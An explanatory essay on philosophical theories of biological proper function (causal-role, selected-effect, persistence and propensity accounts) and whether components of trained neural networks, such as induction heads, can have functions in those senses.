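# Proper function in trained neural networks: selection-based, propensity and teleosemantic accounts

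## What a proper function is, and what the parts of a trained network are

The proper function of a thing is what it is for, not everything it happens to do. Philosophers of biology have developed the idea mainly with organs as examples, most often the heart. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, takes up room in the chest and warms the tissue around it, but it isn't for any of those things. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, and doctors call it diseased because it fails to perform that function.

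The same question comes up for artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind current language models. Engineers choose a network's overall layout, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside it. Researchers who later examine the network find parts that seem to do particular jobs, and it is natural to say that one part is for copying names and another is for keeping track of quotation marks. Whether such a claim is literally true depends on what a function is, which philosophers disagree about.

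### What a theory of function has to deliver

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) sets out three demands that recur in the literature. A theory should distinguish functions from accidental usefulness. It should allow for malfunction, in which an item fails to perform its proper function. It should also give functions a role in explanation, which for most theorists means explaining why the item is there at all. Not everyone accepts all three, and they are not strict tests, but they are a fair guide to the dispute.

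An effect is not a function just because it is useful or regular. Noses hold up glasses well, and millions of people depend on this, but nobody thinks noses are for holding up glasses. The heart thumps with every beat, but thumping is not its function.

A malfunctioning item has a function that it fails to perform, and this is harder to explain than it looks. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who coined the term "proper function", gives the example in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) of a can opener so defective that it will not open a can however hard one forces it. Its function is still to open cans. Millikan argues that this is not because most can openers work and the defective one resembles them. What most items of a kind achieve cannot be the standard, since the typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. Resemblance does not bring an item under the standard either, since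 a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, not even a bad one. Being defective also differs from being a borderline case. A monograph, for example, may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book. A theory of function therefore has to explain what places the defective can opener under a norm that it fails to meet.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most theorists who call functions normative mean only that an item can have a function it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. This sense of "normative" implies nothing about what anyone ought to do, so a part of a network could have a proper function whose performance is bad for everybody who uses the network.

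The last demand is that a function should help to explain why the thing that has it is there. The philosopher Matteo Mossio and his co-authors (2009) write that saying the heart's function is to pump blood gives pumping a special relevance to the existence and structure of hearts. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) gives the usual explanation, in which the pumping of ancestral hearts kept ancestors alive to reproduce and so helped to cause today's hearts, while the thumping of those ancestral hearts contributed nothing. The essay also raises a difficulty that any account basing functions on the past has to resolve. A person's heart is supposed to pump that person's blood, but the pumping that helped to cause it moved other people's blood.

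### Causal-role function

A rival notion of function does not depend on any of this. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from how engineers and physiologists explain what a complicated system can do. They explain the capacity of the whole by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way these are organised. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do one small task and the tasks happen in the right order. A station's workers and machines could do many things, but the station's function is whichever capacity the explanation uses.

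In his definition, an item x functions as a φ-er in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, when two conditions hold:

1. x is capable of φ-ing in s;
2. A adequately explains the capacity of s to ψ, in part by citing the capacity of x to φ.

If x is the heart, φ is pumping, s is the circulatory system and ψ is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes, we get the familiar answer that the heart's function is to pump. But the answer depends on the choice of ψ. Cummins considers an analysis of "circulatory noise", the sound that a mammal's vessels and organs make together, in which the heart supplies the throb. He does not flatly prohibit calling the throb a function, but he gives criteria for how worthwhile such an analysis is. It is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity of the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the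 more the organisation contributes. Explaining a big noise by small noises does poorly on these criteria. Critics have raised similar cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* discusses one in which a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Cummins can call the analysis of the pipe uninteresting, but his account has no way to distinguish the dirt, which is there by accident, from a heart valve, which is not.

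The account also leaves no room for malfunction. Condition 1 requires that the item be capable of the thing in question, so a heart with a large enough hole in it has not failed at circulating blood; it "simply lacks that function", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cummins also denies that an item's function explains why it is there. He argues that what hearts do in vertebrates is causally irrelevant to why vertebrates have them, and that a different pump would have circulated the blood just as well. He allows an exception for artifacts. The upright piece of a sundial is there because it casts a shadow, in the sense that somebody put it there because they believed it would. If a block of stone had merely fallen onto an old mosaic and villagers had used it to tell the time for centuries, it would work as a sundial, but its shadow would not explain why it was there.

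None of this refutes Cummins, who was defining a different notion of function. Millikan distinguishes the two by their wording. Cummins's notion is expressed by "functions as", as when clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle or a rock functions as a paperweight. Hers is expressed by "the function of", and clouds have no function in that sense because they are not for anything. In *Function Without Purpose* (1994), the philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder defend the causal-role notion as indispensable in anatomy, where researchers can measure what a muscle does but can rarely establish what past selection did to it. Someone who studies a trained network is in much the same position, though with better instruments. They can measure the causal roles of the network's parts, but it is harder to establish whether there are any further facts about what those parts are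 for.

### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how it does this computation, and large models have many billions of them. A *neuron* is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple mathematical function to the total to produce one output number.

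Most current language models are transformers. A transformer has a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to that vector. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. For a given position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a blend of information from those positions in those proportions. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a word when the word's position gets a large proportion.

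Two other kinds of part are less like organs. A *feature direction* is a direction in the space of vectors. The further a vector extends along it, the more strongly the network registers some property, such as the text being in French. A direction can involve hundreds of neurons, each of which can contribute to many directions. A *circuit* is a group of heads, neurons or directions, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable task. Below, "component" means anything on this list, from a single weight to a circuit.

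Training starts from random weights. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word in the actual text is "sugar". The *loss* is the number that measures the network's error, and for a single prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave "sugar" a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave one twentieth, about 3.0. Training averages this over very many predictions and then changes every weight a little, by the rule

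new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight increased and all the others stayed the same. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01. The new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48, and that change alone lowers the loss by about 0.04. With a slope of −2 the weight would have risen to 0.52, and with a slope of zero it would not have changed. Gradient descent updates every weight in this way at once, then repeats the process on a new batch of text, often hundreds of thousands of times. (Practical versions adjust the step size during training, but that doesn't matter here.) The rule refers only to individual weights and the loss, so any useful organisation at the level of heads, directions or circuits results from many small changes to individual weights.

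Developers usually train in stages. In *pre-training*, the long first stage, the network learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues from the resulting weights with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or with a different measure of error, such as one built from human ratings of the model's answers. This stage adjusts the weights to reduce a different loss, and a component that arose under the first loss may still operate under the second.

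### What ablation shows

The most common way to find out what a component contributes is to ablate it and see what changes. Ablation means removing or neutralising the component, for example by replacing a head's output with zeros or its average value. Trott and a co-author ablated heads that seemed to help small language models settle the meaning of ambiguous words. "Lamb" in "marinated lamb" is closer in meaning to "roasted lamb" than to "friendly lamb", and at some point in training the models' internal vectors began to reflect this. At about the same time, some heads in the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, began to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that resolved it. Ablating such heads hurt performance more than ablating random ones, but did no harm early in training, before the model could distinguish the meanings.

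That is good evidence of a causal role, and Trott claims no more than that. Performance fell but did not collapse, particularly in larger models, where several heads overlapped in what they did. When the researchers varied the test sentences, the heads in the smaller models turned out to be doing something cruder than the first result suggested, closer to attending to the previous word, whatever it was. This resolves "marinated lamb" because "marinated" comes just before "lamb". Such a head could be for resolving ambiguity, or it could be for picking up the previous word, with the resolved ambiguity as a useful side effect. The drop in performance would be the same in either case, so it can't show which function the head has.

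The limitation is general. Removing a heart stops the circulation, but it also stops the thumping, so a surgeon who set out to measure noise would find the heart essential to it. The result of an ablation depends on what the experimenter chooses to measure, which is the relativity to ψ in Cummins's definition. A component can also have a function even if ablating it has no measurable effect. Cummins observes that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although a healthy right kidney would remove the waste without it. Ablating a broken component can also have no effect. Removing a heart that has already stopped does not make the circulation any worse, and the experiment alone cannot distinguish an organ that is failing to perform its function from tissue that never had one.

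### The induction head

The induction head is a good running example because researchers understand its workings unusually well. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. According to a teaching chapter by the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, researchers at the AI company Anthropic first found such heads while studying very small transformers with two layers of attention.

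If each word and the full stop is one token, the text "Orla Finch fed the cat. Orla" has seven positions, with "Orla" at the first and seventh and "Finch" at the second. In the simplest version, two heads each do part of the task.

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it and adds a record of what it finds there. The vector at position 2 now carries two pieces of information, that the token here is "Finch" and that the token before it was "Orla".
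2. The induction head, in a later layer, operates at position 7. It scores the earlier positions by how well their record of the preceding token matches the current token, "Orla". Position 2 matches, and gets nearly all the attention.
3. The induction head then carries the identity of the token at position 2 over to position 7, in a form that raises the probability of "Finch" as the next token.

Suppose this raises the probability of "Finch" from 0.02 to 0.6. If "Finch" does come next, the loss on that prediction drops from about 3.9 to about 0.5. The procedure requires no grammar or knowledge of names, and it would work equally well on a repeated string of nonsense.

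When the head raises the probability of the token it copies, it lowers the probability of others, since probabilities must sum to one. If the second Orla is Orla Byrne, the head pushes the prediction towards the wrong surname. Olsson and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary and indirect evidence that induction heads may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. So "it copies what came next last time", "it supports in-context learning" and "it lowers the loss" can all be true of one head, as can descriptions of its side effects and errors. Ablation can test each description as a claim about causal role.

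The explanation of the sundial's function does not apply to an attention head that copies. Anthropic's engineers decided how many attention heads their models would have and in which layers, but they did not design any head to copy. They found the copying heads only by examining the models afterwards. Something other than design would therefore have to make copying a head's function, rather than merely something it does. Some philosophers would look for this in the history of training, and others in what the head is now disposed to do for the network that contains it.

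## Accounts that tie function to past selection

People explain why hearts exist by what hearts do, but a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping cannot have brought it into existence. A family of theories is meant to show how such an explanation can still be literally true by appealing to the past. The theories differ on what must have happened in the past for something to have a function, so whether a part of a trained network could have one depends on which theory is right.

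### Wright's formula

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the first influential version in 1973. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when

1. X is there because it does Z;
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and pumping blood is a result of their being there. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why we have noses, so the first condition rules this out as a function. The formula also covers artifacts, since "because" can refer to a designer's reasons as well as to evolution.

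Wright's account also covers things that have no function. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose laser draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The scientist notices a leak in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas is escaping because the leak is there. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but letting out gas isn't the leak's function, and we wouldn't say the leak had malfunctioned if a crumb of rubber blocked it.

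Any effect that sustains its own cause satisfies Wright's formula. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, recounts how Millikan started from a similar idea and saw that it would give functions to the stages of the water cycle, because each round of evaporation and rain helps to cause the next. Wright's wording also has trouble with malfunction, since a heart that cannot pump isn't there because it pumps.

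Later theories dealt with both faults by basing an item's function on what earlier items of the same kind did and were selected for doing. This also resolves the difficulty about other people's blood, because each ancestral heart pumped its owner's blood, and a heart today has the function of doing the same for its owner.

### Neander: what the type was selected for

The philosopher Karen Neander (1991) defined an item's proper function as what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their reproductive success, counting their help to relatives) and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces such items. The leak in the hose has no function under this definition because it has no ancestors.

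Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, condense this definition and several like it into four conditions. If the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, as many biologists think, then:

1. some ancestral populations contained both striped and plain animals;
2. stripes caused the striped animals to suffer fewer bites than the plain ones;
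3. having fewer bites caused some striped ancestors to leave more offspring than they would have left with plain coats;
4. selection for stripes, on account of this advantage, has influenced how common stripes are now.

The first condition is easy to overlook. If every zebra had always had stripes, the stripes might have kept flies away for a million years without ever being selected over an alternative.

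This view explains how a trait can malfunction. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, points out that whether a trait has a function depends entirely on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present dispositions. A drawback is that an item with no history has no function, however well it works, which will matter when someone copies or edits a network's parts.

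The definitions don't settle how large a part selection must have played. In the philosopher Paul Griffiths's 1993 version, an effect counts as a function if a selective explanation of the trait's frequency has to include it, even when the trait survived mostly by luck. Christie and colleagues, who include Griffiths, now criticize the whole approach for this vagueness. Theorists also disagree about timing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith requires success under selection in the recent past, so a trait can lose a function that first made it common. Neander's definition also assumes that we can tell which items belong to the same type without first knowing their function.

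Read literally, her definition excludes networks, since an attention head has no genotype and belongs to no organism with ancestors. Millikan's is more abstract.

### Millikan: copies and families

Millikan's 1984 theory starts from copying. In her sense, B is a reproduction of A when B resembles A in some respect because A was that way, so that if A had differed in that respect, B would have too. A photocopy reproduces the marks on the original page, though usually not the thickness of the paper. A child's left arm does not reproduce a parent's left arm, because the child would still have been born with one if both parents had lost theirs when young.

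Items linked by copying in this way form a *reproductively established family*. Genes form such a family directly. Hearts form one indirectly, because genes from such a family produce them, and producing hearts is one of those genes' functions. A malformed heart is still a member because it came from the same kind of process, even if the process went wrong.

Suppose m is a member of such a family and the family has some character C, such as a certain structure of heart. Then m has F as a *direct proper function* when

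1. some of m's ancestors did F;
2. partly because C causes F, having C went together with doing F across a set of items that included those ancestors and other items without C;
3. one legitimate explanation of why m exists mentions this correlation, because the correlation led to the copying of m or to the spread of its family.

The second condition separates selection *for* an effect from selection *of* whatever comes with it. Selection has made thumping hearts common because they pump. The condition also excludes the Earth's position and velocity, which would qualify if copying were enough. This year's position and velocity reproduce themselves next year, and if they were different now, they would be different then. But no correlation across rival items explains why the Earth is where it is.

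An item can have a direct proper function that most items of its kind never perform. Most sperm, for example, never fertilise an egg. Millikan therefore defines *Normal conditions*, with a capital N, as the conditions that explain how past items performed their function when they did. For sperm, these include the presence of an egg, even though most sperm never meet one.

Some mechanisms have the function of producing whatever suits the current circumstances. Millikan calls such a function *relational*. Her example is the pigment system in a chameleon's skin, whose relational function is to match the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. Biologists suspect that the colours also serve as signals, but this doesn't affect the example. If the chameleon is sitting on a particular green and brown plant, the pigment system also has, for the moment, an *adapted* proper function, which is to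 produce this particular green and brown, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before.

A *derived proper function* belongs to something that a mechanism produces. When a honeybee has found nectar, a mechanism in the bee produces a dance whose form corresponds to the nectar's location, and other bees fly there. If the nectar lies to the southeast, the dance has the derived function of sending other bees southeast. The dance gets this function from the mechanism that produced it. Although selection never favoured this particular dance, it favoured the mechanism's ancestors for guiding bees to nectar.

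Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the functions a product can acquire in this way are those its producer performs by first making the product. For example, the bee's mechanism makes a dance that sends bees somewhere, and those bees bring in nectar, so directing the bees and bringing in nectar are derived functions of the dance. The production only has to approximate the way such mechanisms worked when they succeeded, and Millikan doesn't define how closely. A botched dance can therefore still have a function that it fails to perform.

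### Garson: persistence without copying

Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but the brain keeps some and eliminates others, often according to what they do. Garson and Papineau give a simplified example in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. A rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. When the rat approaches something red, the synapse from the red-responding neuron is active, and the rat eats and gets a reward. When it approaches something blue, the synapse from the blue-responding neuron is active, but the rat gets no reward. As a result, the brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second.

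Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving synapse has the function of causing feeding, because the brain kept it for doing that. A successful synapse could also help its neuron get the nourishment to grow more synapses, but these wouldn't be copies of the first. Garson and Papineau compare this to a mother who enjoys her first child so much that she has a second, who exists partly because of the first but isn't a copy of it.

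Garson's generalized selected effects theory therefore drops the requirement of copying. A trait's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more, or simply last longer, than others in its population. Garson argues that philosophers accepted the older theory because it explains why traits are there and how they can malfunction. His main reason for preferring the generalized theory is that it explains both just as well without a restriction that nobody has justified.

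Defenders of Millikan can answer that her theory already covers the rat. Evolution gave the rat a mechanism for strengthening whichever synapses lead to reward, and the surviving synapse gets a derived function from that mechanism. Garson has conceded that this explanation works but finds it roundabout. Roloff replies that ascribing a derived function is just describing an ordinary relational function in a particular setting, so derived functions add nothing extra to the theory.

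Garson and Papineau disagree with Roloff about the functions of synapses strengthened by drugs. Dopamine normally strengthens synapses after an action has brought a reward, but amphetamine releases dopamine without a reward and so strengthens the synapses that led the animal to take it. Garson and Papineau argue that these synapses acquire the function of making the animal seek the drug, and that no such function derives from the normal reward system. Roloff answers that the synapses do have derived functions, because Millikan never required the producing mechanism's circumstances to be fully Normal. He grants that this gives no reason to reject functions based on persistence. An item could have both kinds of function. A derived function depends on what the producing mechanism is for, while a persistence function depends on what the item itself did that kept it in place.

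### The charge that rocks have functions

Dropping the requirement of copying can give functions to too many things, which philosophers call the liberality problem. Soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, so the hard ones are in effect retained because they are hard. But nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson takes the problem seriously because he wants a definition guided by what biologists ascribe functions to, and they don't ascribe proper functions to rocks.

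Garson's first answer was that selection happens in a population, a set of individuals that affect each other's chances of surviving, persisting or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach don't affect each other, but Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do, because the waves grind them together and the hard ones wear down the soft. Garson then added that the members of a population must be densely connected, measured as the number of actual interactions divided by the number of possible ones. In a row of ten rocks where each touches only its neighbours, 9 of the 45 possible pairs interact, a ratio of 0.2. Roloff replies that in a pile of three rocks that all touch, the ratio is 1. Brandon Conley suggested shaking a container of rocks until they have all collided with each other.

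Peter Schulte supplied the missing distinction between competing animals and colliding rocks. When two mice run for one pellet of food, the faster mouse harms the slower one by doing what benefits itself. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and even wears itself down a little. Garson accepts this distinction but changes the definition, because Schulte's would count an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it as competing with the others that drink there. In Garson's 2024 version, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect each other's prospects because their use of a common resource affects each other's ability to use it. The effect may be helpful or harmful. Colliding rocks do not form a population under this definition because they are not using up anything that other rocks need.

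This deals with the rocks but raises a question about the rat. In Garson and Papineau's example, the second synapse disappears because it brought no reward, and it would have disappeared even if the first synapse had not existed. Real synapses may well compete for some limited supply. If they do, the argument that they have functions must appeal to that competition, not only to differences in reward.

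The older theory faces such cases too, even though it requires copying. Garson cites clay crystals, which can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and an imaginary machine that happens to duplicate the smoothest ball bearings. Both cases involve copying and selection, but neither the crystals nor the smoothness of the bearings has a proper function.

Roloff made his criticisms before the definition was revised, but some still apply. He argues that nothing determines which population is the right one. An animal's neurons die when it does, so in a sense they also compete with everything that competes with the animal, including its rivals' neurons. Requiring a shared resource narrows the population, but two animals' neurons may depend on the same scarce food. In his later paper, Roloff cites the 2024 version and still regards delimiting a population as the hardest part. *Generalized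 Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the phrase "of the same type" is either arbitrary or fails to exclude competition between species, and proposes restricting functions to cases of "selection for service".

Roloff also objects that persistence explains less than copying does. Copying can make a trait spread, whereas a population that only persists shrinks as the losers disappear. Persistence also preserves nearly all of an individual's properties at once. The rat's synapse keeps its length and position along with its tendency to cause feeding. So a persistence function explains why this individual is still here, but not why individuals of some kind have one trait rather than another. Roloff concludes that persistence functions are at best marginal cases. He allows that the second point is no direct obstacle to ascribing them, which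 seems right, since only the tendency to cause feeding explains why the synapse survived.

### Shea: stabilised functions

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes a notion of function for a theory of what mental states represent, not as an account of function in biology. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (Shea, 2024) describes a *stabilised function* as, roughly, an outcome that occurs now because it occurred in the past. Shea agrees that this definition, which is close to Wright's formula, is too loose, so he restricts it to three processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to persistence.

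Learning from feedback is the important addition. Suppose a child learns to throw a ball into a basket by watching where each throw lands. Her throws now go in because earlier throws that went in, or nearly did, shaped the later ones. So getting the ball into the basket is plausibly a stabilised function of her throwing. We can say this without deciding whether a successful throw leaves copies of itself, or what population of throws it belonged to.

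Shea calls an outcome a *task function* if it combines stabilisation with robustness, meaning that the system brings it about from a range of starting points and in spite of disturbances. Boorse's leak would do badly on robustness, since an open window might have saved the scientist and ended the leak. Shea's functions are primarily outcomes of a whole system, and its internal states help explain how it came to produce those outcomes reliably. For a language model, the obvious candidate outcome would be a correct prediction, and a head would matter for its part in producing that prediction.

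### Whether a selected effect explains the trait

The main argument for all these theories has been that they let a thing's function explain why it is there. Christie and colleagues argue that selected effects explain this only when the environment of selection stays the same, and that it often changes.

If flies always prefer zebras with plain coats, stripes spread because they reduce bites, and the function explains the trait. Now suppose that the flies evolve to specialise in whichever pattern is most common. Stripes then reduce bites only while they are rare, and would attract flies if most animals had them. The four conditions still hold, so reducing bites still counts as the function of stripes. But a biologist would explain the stripes by their rarity, which the function leaves out.

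Their real case is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds are aggressive and win nest holes, while black-headed birds avoid fights and put more effort into raising their young. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, sets out the standard model of such a contest. Let V be the value of the nest hole, C the cost of losing a fight, and p the share of aggressive birds. An aggressive bird takes V from a passive one, two aggressive birds average (V − C)/2 each, and two passive birds get V/2 each. The expected payoffs are

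aggressive: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

passive: (1 − p)V/2

The two payoffs are equal when p = V/C. With V = 1 and C = 4, a quarter of the birds are aggressive at equilibrium and both types get a payoff of 0.375. The share in the wild population is close to this, with about one red-headed bird to three black-headed ones. The selected effect of aggression is winning nest holes, but this doesn't explain why the share is a quarter, or why the passive birds haven't died out.

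Christie and colleagues argue that Millikan's Normal conditions do not help because they cover only the occasions on which a trait succeeded. Consider an organism that leaves 1 descendant in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, and a cautious rival that leaves 0.71 in either. The first has the higher average, 0.75, but growth multiplies from year to year. After one good and one bad year, the first has 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 times its starting numbers, and the rival has 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.504 times. Explaining the rival's success therefore requires looking at both good and bad years.

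Okasha accepts much of this but denies that it is a serious problem. He argues that winning nest holes is an essential part of explaining why finches are aggressive, and that no function was ever the whole explanation of a trait, even in simple cases. Talk of functions is objective if the function can be inferred from the full history, even if the history cannot be inferred from the function. Shea adds that a theory of representation has good reason to single out past successes, since it uses them to specify what counts as success.

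These replies seem sufficient for populations that reach a stable equilibrium. But if a function only has to be part of the explanation, selected effects are no longer the only functions that explain, because functions on rival accounts can meet that standard too. Christie and colleagues remark that even the thump of the heart would qualify, since stethoscopes have saved many lives. Okasha also concedes that populations that never reach a stable equilibrium remain a problem. This matters for networks, where all the other weights are changing while any one component takes shape.

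The theories differ on what must have happened in the past for something to have a function. The table lists their requirements for comparison with what gradient descent does to a component.

| Theory | Copying | Competition | Persistence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Not required | Not required | Enough, if the item is there because of its effect | Only in the sense that the effect helps to explain why the item is there |
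| Neander | Required, through the inheritance of genotypes | Required, as selection among genotypes | Not enough | Not enough |
| Millikan, direct functions | Required, directly or through a producer with its own function | Required, as a contrast with items that lack the character | Not enough | Counts only if it leads to copying |
| Millikan, derived functions | Not required of the item, but its producer's function must go back to copying | Not required of the item | Not required | Not required, though the producer may work by feedback |
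| Garson | Not required | Requires a population whose members affect each other's use of a common resource, by competing or cooperating | Enough, if the effect made the item outlast others | Counts if it retains one item over another within such a population |
| Shea | Required only where natural selection is the stabilising process | Required only where natural selection is the stabilising process | One of three sufficient processes | Learning from feedback is one of three sufficient processes |

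## Accounts that tie function to present dispositions

In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) argue that a function is a kind of disposition. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, whether or not anyone ever drops it and however it was made. Similarly, an item's function would depend on what it now tends to do for its bearer. On this account, a bee's sting is for stinging because of what it tends to do for the bee, even though most bees never sting. Selected effects theories instead explain the sting's function by what the stings of earlier bees did. If Bigelow and Pargetter are right, we could find out what an attention head is for by examining the trained network, without knowing anything about its training.

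### The propensity account

Bigelow and Pargetter model their account of function on biological fitness. Fitness is usually treated as a disposition, in reply to critics of Darwin who complained that "the survival of the fittest" is empty because the fittest are simply the ones that survive. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell illustrates this with identical twins in the same environment, one of whom happens to die before having offspring (Mitchell (1995), in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*). The twins were equally fit, so fitness differs from actual success and can help to explain it. Bigelow and Pargetter think selected effects theories make function empty in the way the critics thought fitness was, because if a trait's function consists in its having helped the trait to persist, the function can't also explain why the trait persisted.

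On the propensity account, an item has the function of doing F when

1. its disposition to do F improves its bearer's chances of survival;
2. this is so in the bearer's natural habitat.

The disposition must be a standing one. A trait that has helped its bearers only through a run of lucky accidents has no function. Bigelow and Pargetter leave open how large the improvement must be. The disposition might have to raise the chance of survival above some threshold, or only raise it significantly. The definition also applies at smaller scales, so a valve has a function if it helps the heart work, provided the systems around it are working normally.

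### What the account gains by ignoring history

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, give the example of a mutation that enables a bacterium to digest a new kind of sugar. On a selected effects theory, the trait has no function in the first bacterium, because selection hasn't yet favoured it. On the propensity account, the trait has a function at once and may become common because of that function. Similarly, if an attention head's random starting weights happened to make it copy, and this already helped the network, copying would be its function on the propensity account before training had changed any weights.

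Bigelow and Pargetter also imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. They think that hearts in that world would be for pumping blood. Millikan denies that a heart would have this function in a similar case, in which scattered molecules happen to form an exact double of you. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people. She argues that in the real world nothing so complex lacks the right kind of history, so useful dispositions are excellent evidence of functions. But they are not what gives something a function, just as turning litmus paper red is evidence that something is an acid but not what makes it one.

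Mitchell sides with Millikan but thinks the comparison with fool's gold assumes what it is meant to prove. She instead uses a pair of lookalikes from nature, the monarch and viceroy butterflies, whose very similar markings keep birds away from both. Monarchs taste bad because their caterpillars feed on milkweed. Mitchell takes viceroys to be good to eat, though biologists have disputed this. She concludes that the monarch's markings are for warning and the viceroy's are for deceiving, and that only history distinguishes the two functions. But a defender of the propensity account can distinguish them by what happens today when a bird bites each butterfly, since the monarch tastes bad and the viceroy is good to eat.

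Mitchell makes a better objection, about explanation. If the large size of male primates has the function of winning contests for mates, then on the propensity account this function explains why a large male has more offspring than a small one. It doesn't explain why males of the species are large, which is what selected effects theories were meant to explain. Mitchell concludes that the two accounts explain different things and are not really competitors. In a network, a head's present propensity to lower the loss would explain why the network predicts well, but not how the head came to be there.

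Bigelow and Pargetter also admit that, because stethoscopes save lives, their definition awkwardly gives the thump of the heart the function of alerting doctors. They reply that we are reluctant to call this a function because the thump is an automatic by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone, not because of its history. They suggest that a more careful definition might exclude such contributions, but they don't provide one. Such a definition would have to distinguish between effects that always occur together. For example, an induction head cannot raise the probability of one token without lowering the probabilities of others.

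### The natural habitat

No disposition helps its bearer in all conditions. A mouse that runs from cats will not do so under water or just after swallowing cyanide. Any account based on dispositions must therefore specify which conditions count, and Bigelow and Pargetter choose the bearer's natural habitat. An organ's natural habitat includes the rest of the body. If a person's kidneys have failed, a healthy heart may not keep that person alive, but pumping is still the heart's function because it would help if the other organs were healthy.

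The word "healthy" seems to make this account circular. To find out whether the heart has the function of pumping, we have to consider it among healthy organs. But a healthy kidney is presumably one that can perform its function, and to identify that function, we have to consider the kidney among healthy organs, including a healthy heart. Millikan makes the same complaint about "normal conditions", which cannot be defined as conditions in which a thing operates properly if the aim is to define proper operation.

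Millikan concludes that an account of normal conditions has to refer to the past, and in particular to the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them to survive. She considers two alternatives and rejects both. The first is that normal conditions are the average conditions for the species. But if someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and Amos's main disposition under "normal conditions" would be to explode. The second is that they are the conditions in which a mouse would do best, but those would include the absence of cats and a drug against ageing in the drinking water.

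Bigelow and Pargetter partly answer this by saying that "natural habitat" continues to refer to the old environment for a while after a sudden change, and that it is vague when the term shifts to the new one. Amos's habitat would therefore still be on Earth. This appeals to the past, but only to where mice have recently lived, not to their history of selection. For organs, they describe the habitat as a healthy system of the type *usual* for the species. If we drop "healthy" and keep "usual", we can identify the habitat by counting. That removes the circularity, but it makes whatever most members of the species have the standard.

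### When the part itself has failed

Appealing to the natural habitat explains how a healthy organ keeps its function in a sick body, but not how a defective organ keeps its own. A heart with a large enough hole no longer confers the propensity, so on this account, as on Cummins's, it cannot malfunction. For this reason, the philosopher Françoise Longy refuses to equate functions with capacities in *Function and Probability* (2006). She still makes some definite probability of doing F a necessary condition for the function, as part of a theory that also appeals to history.

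The natural reply is that the propensity belongs to the kind of item, rather than to each individual. Hearts in general help people survive, so a defective heart has the function of pumping because it is a heart. Dong and Piccinini report that, according to the philosopher Brandon Conley, an item malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. This account correctly counts one bad heart among many good ones as malfunctioning. But it needs a way to decide which items are similar enough, and Millikan's example of driftwood shaped like an oar shows that resemblance alone can't settle this.

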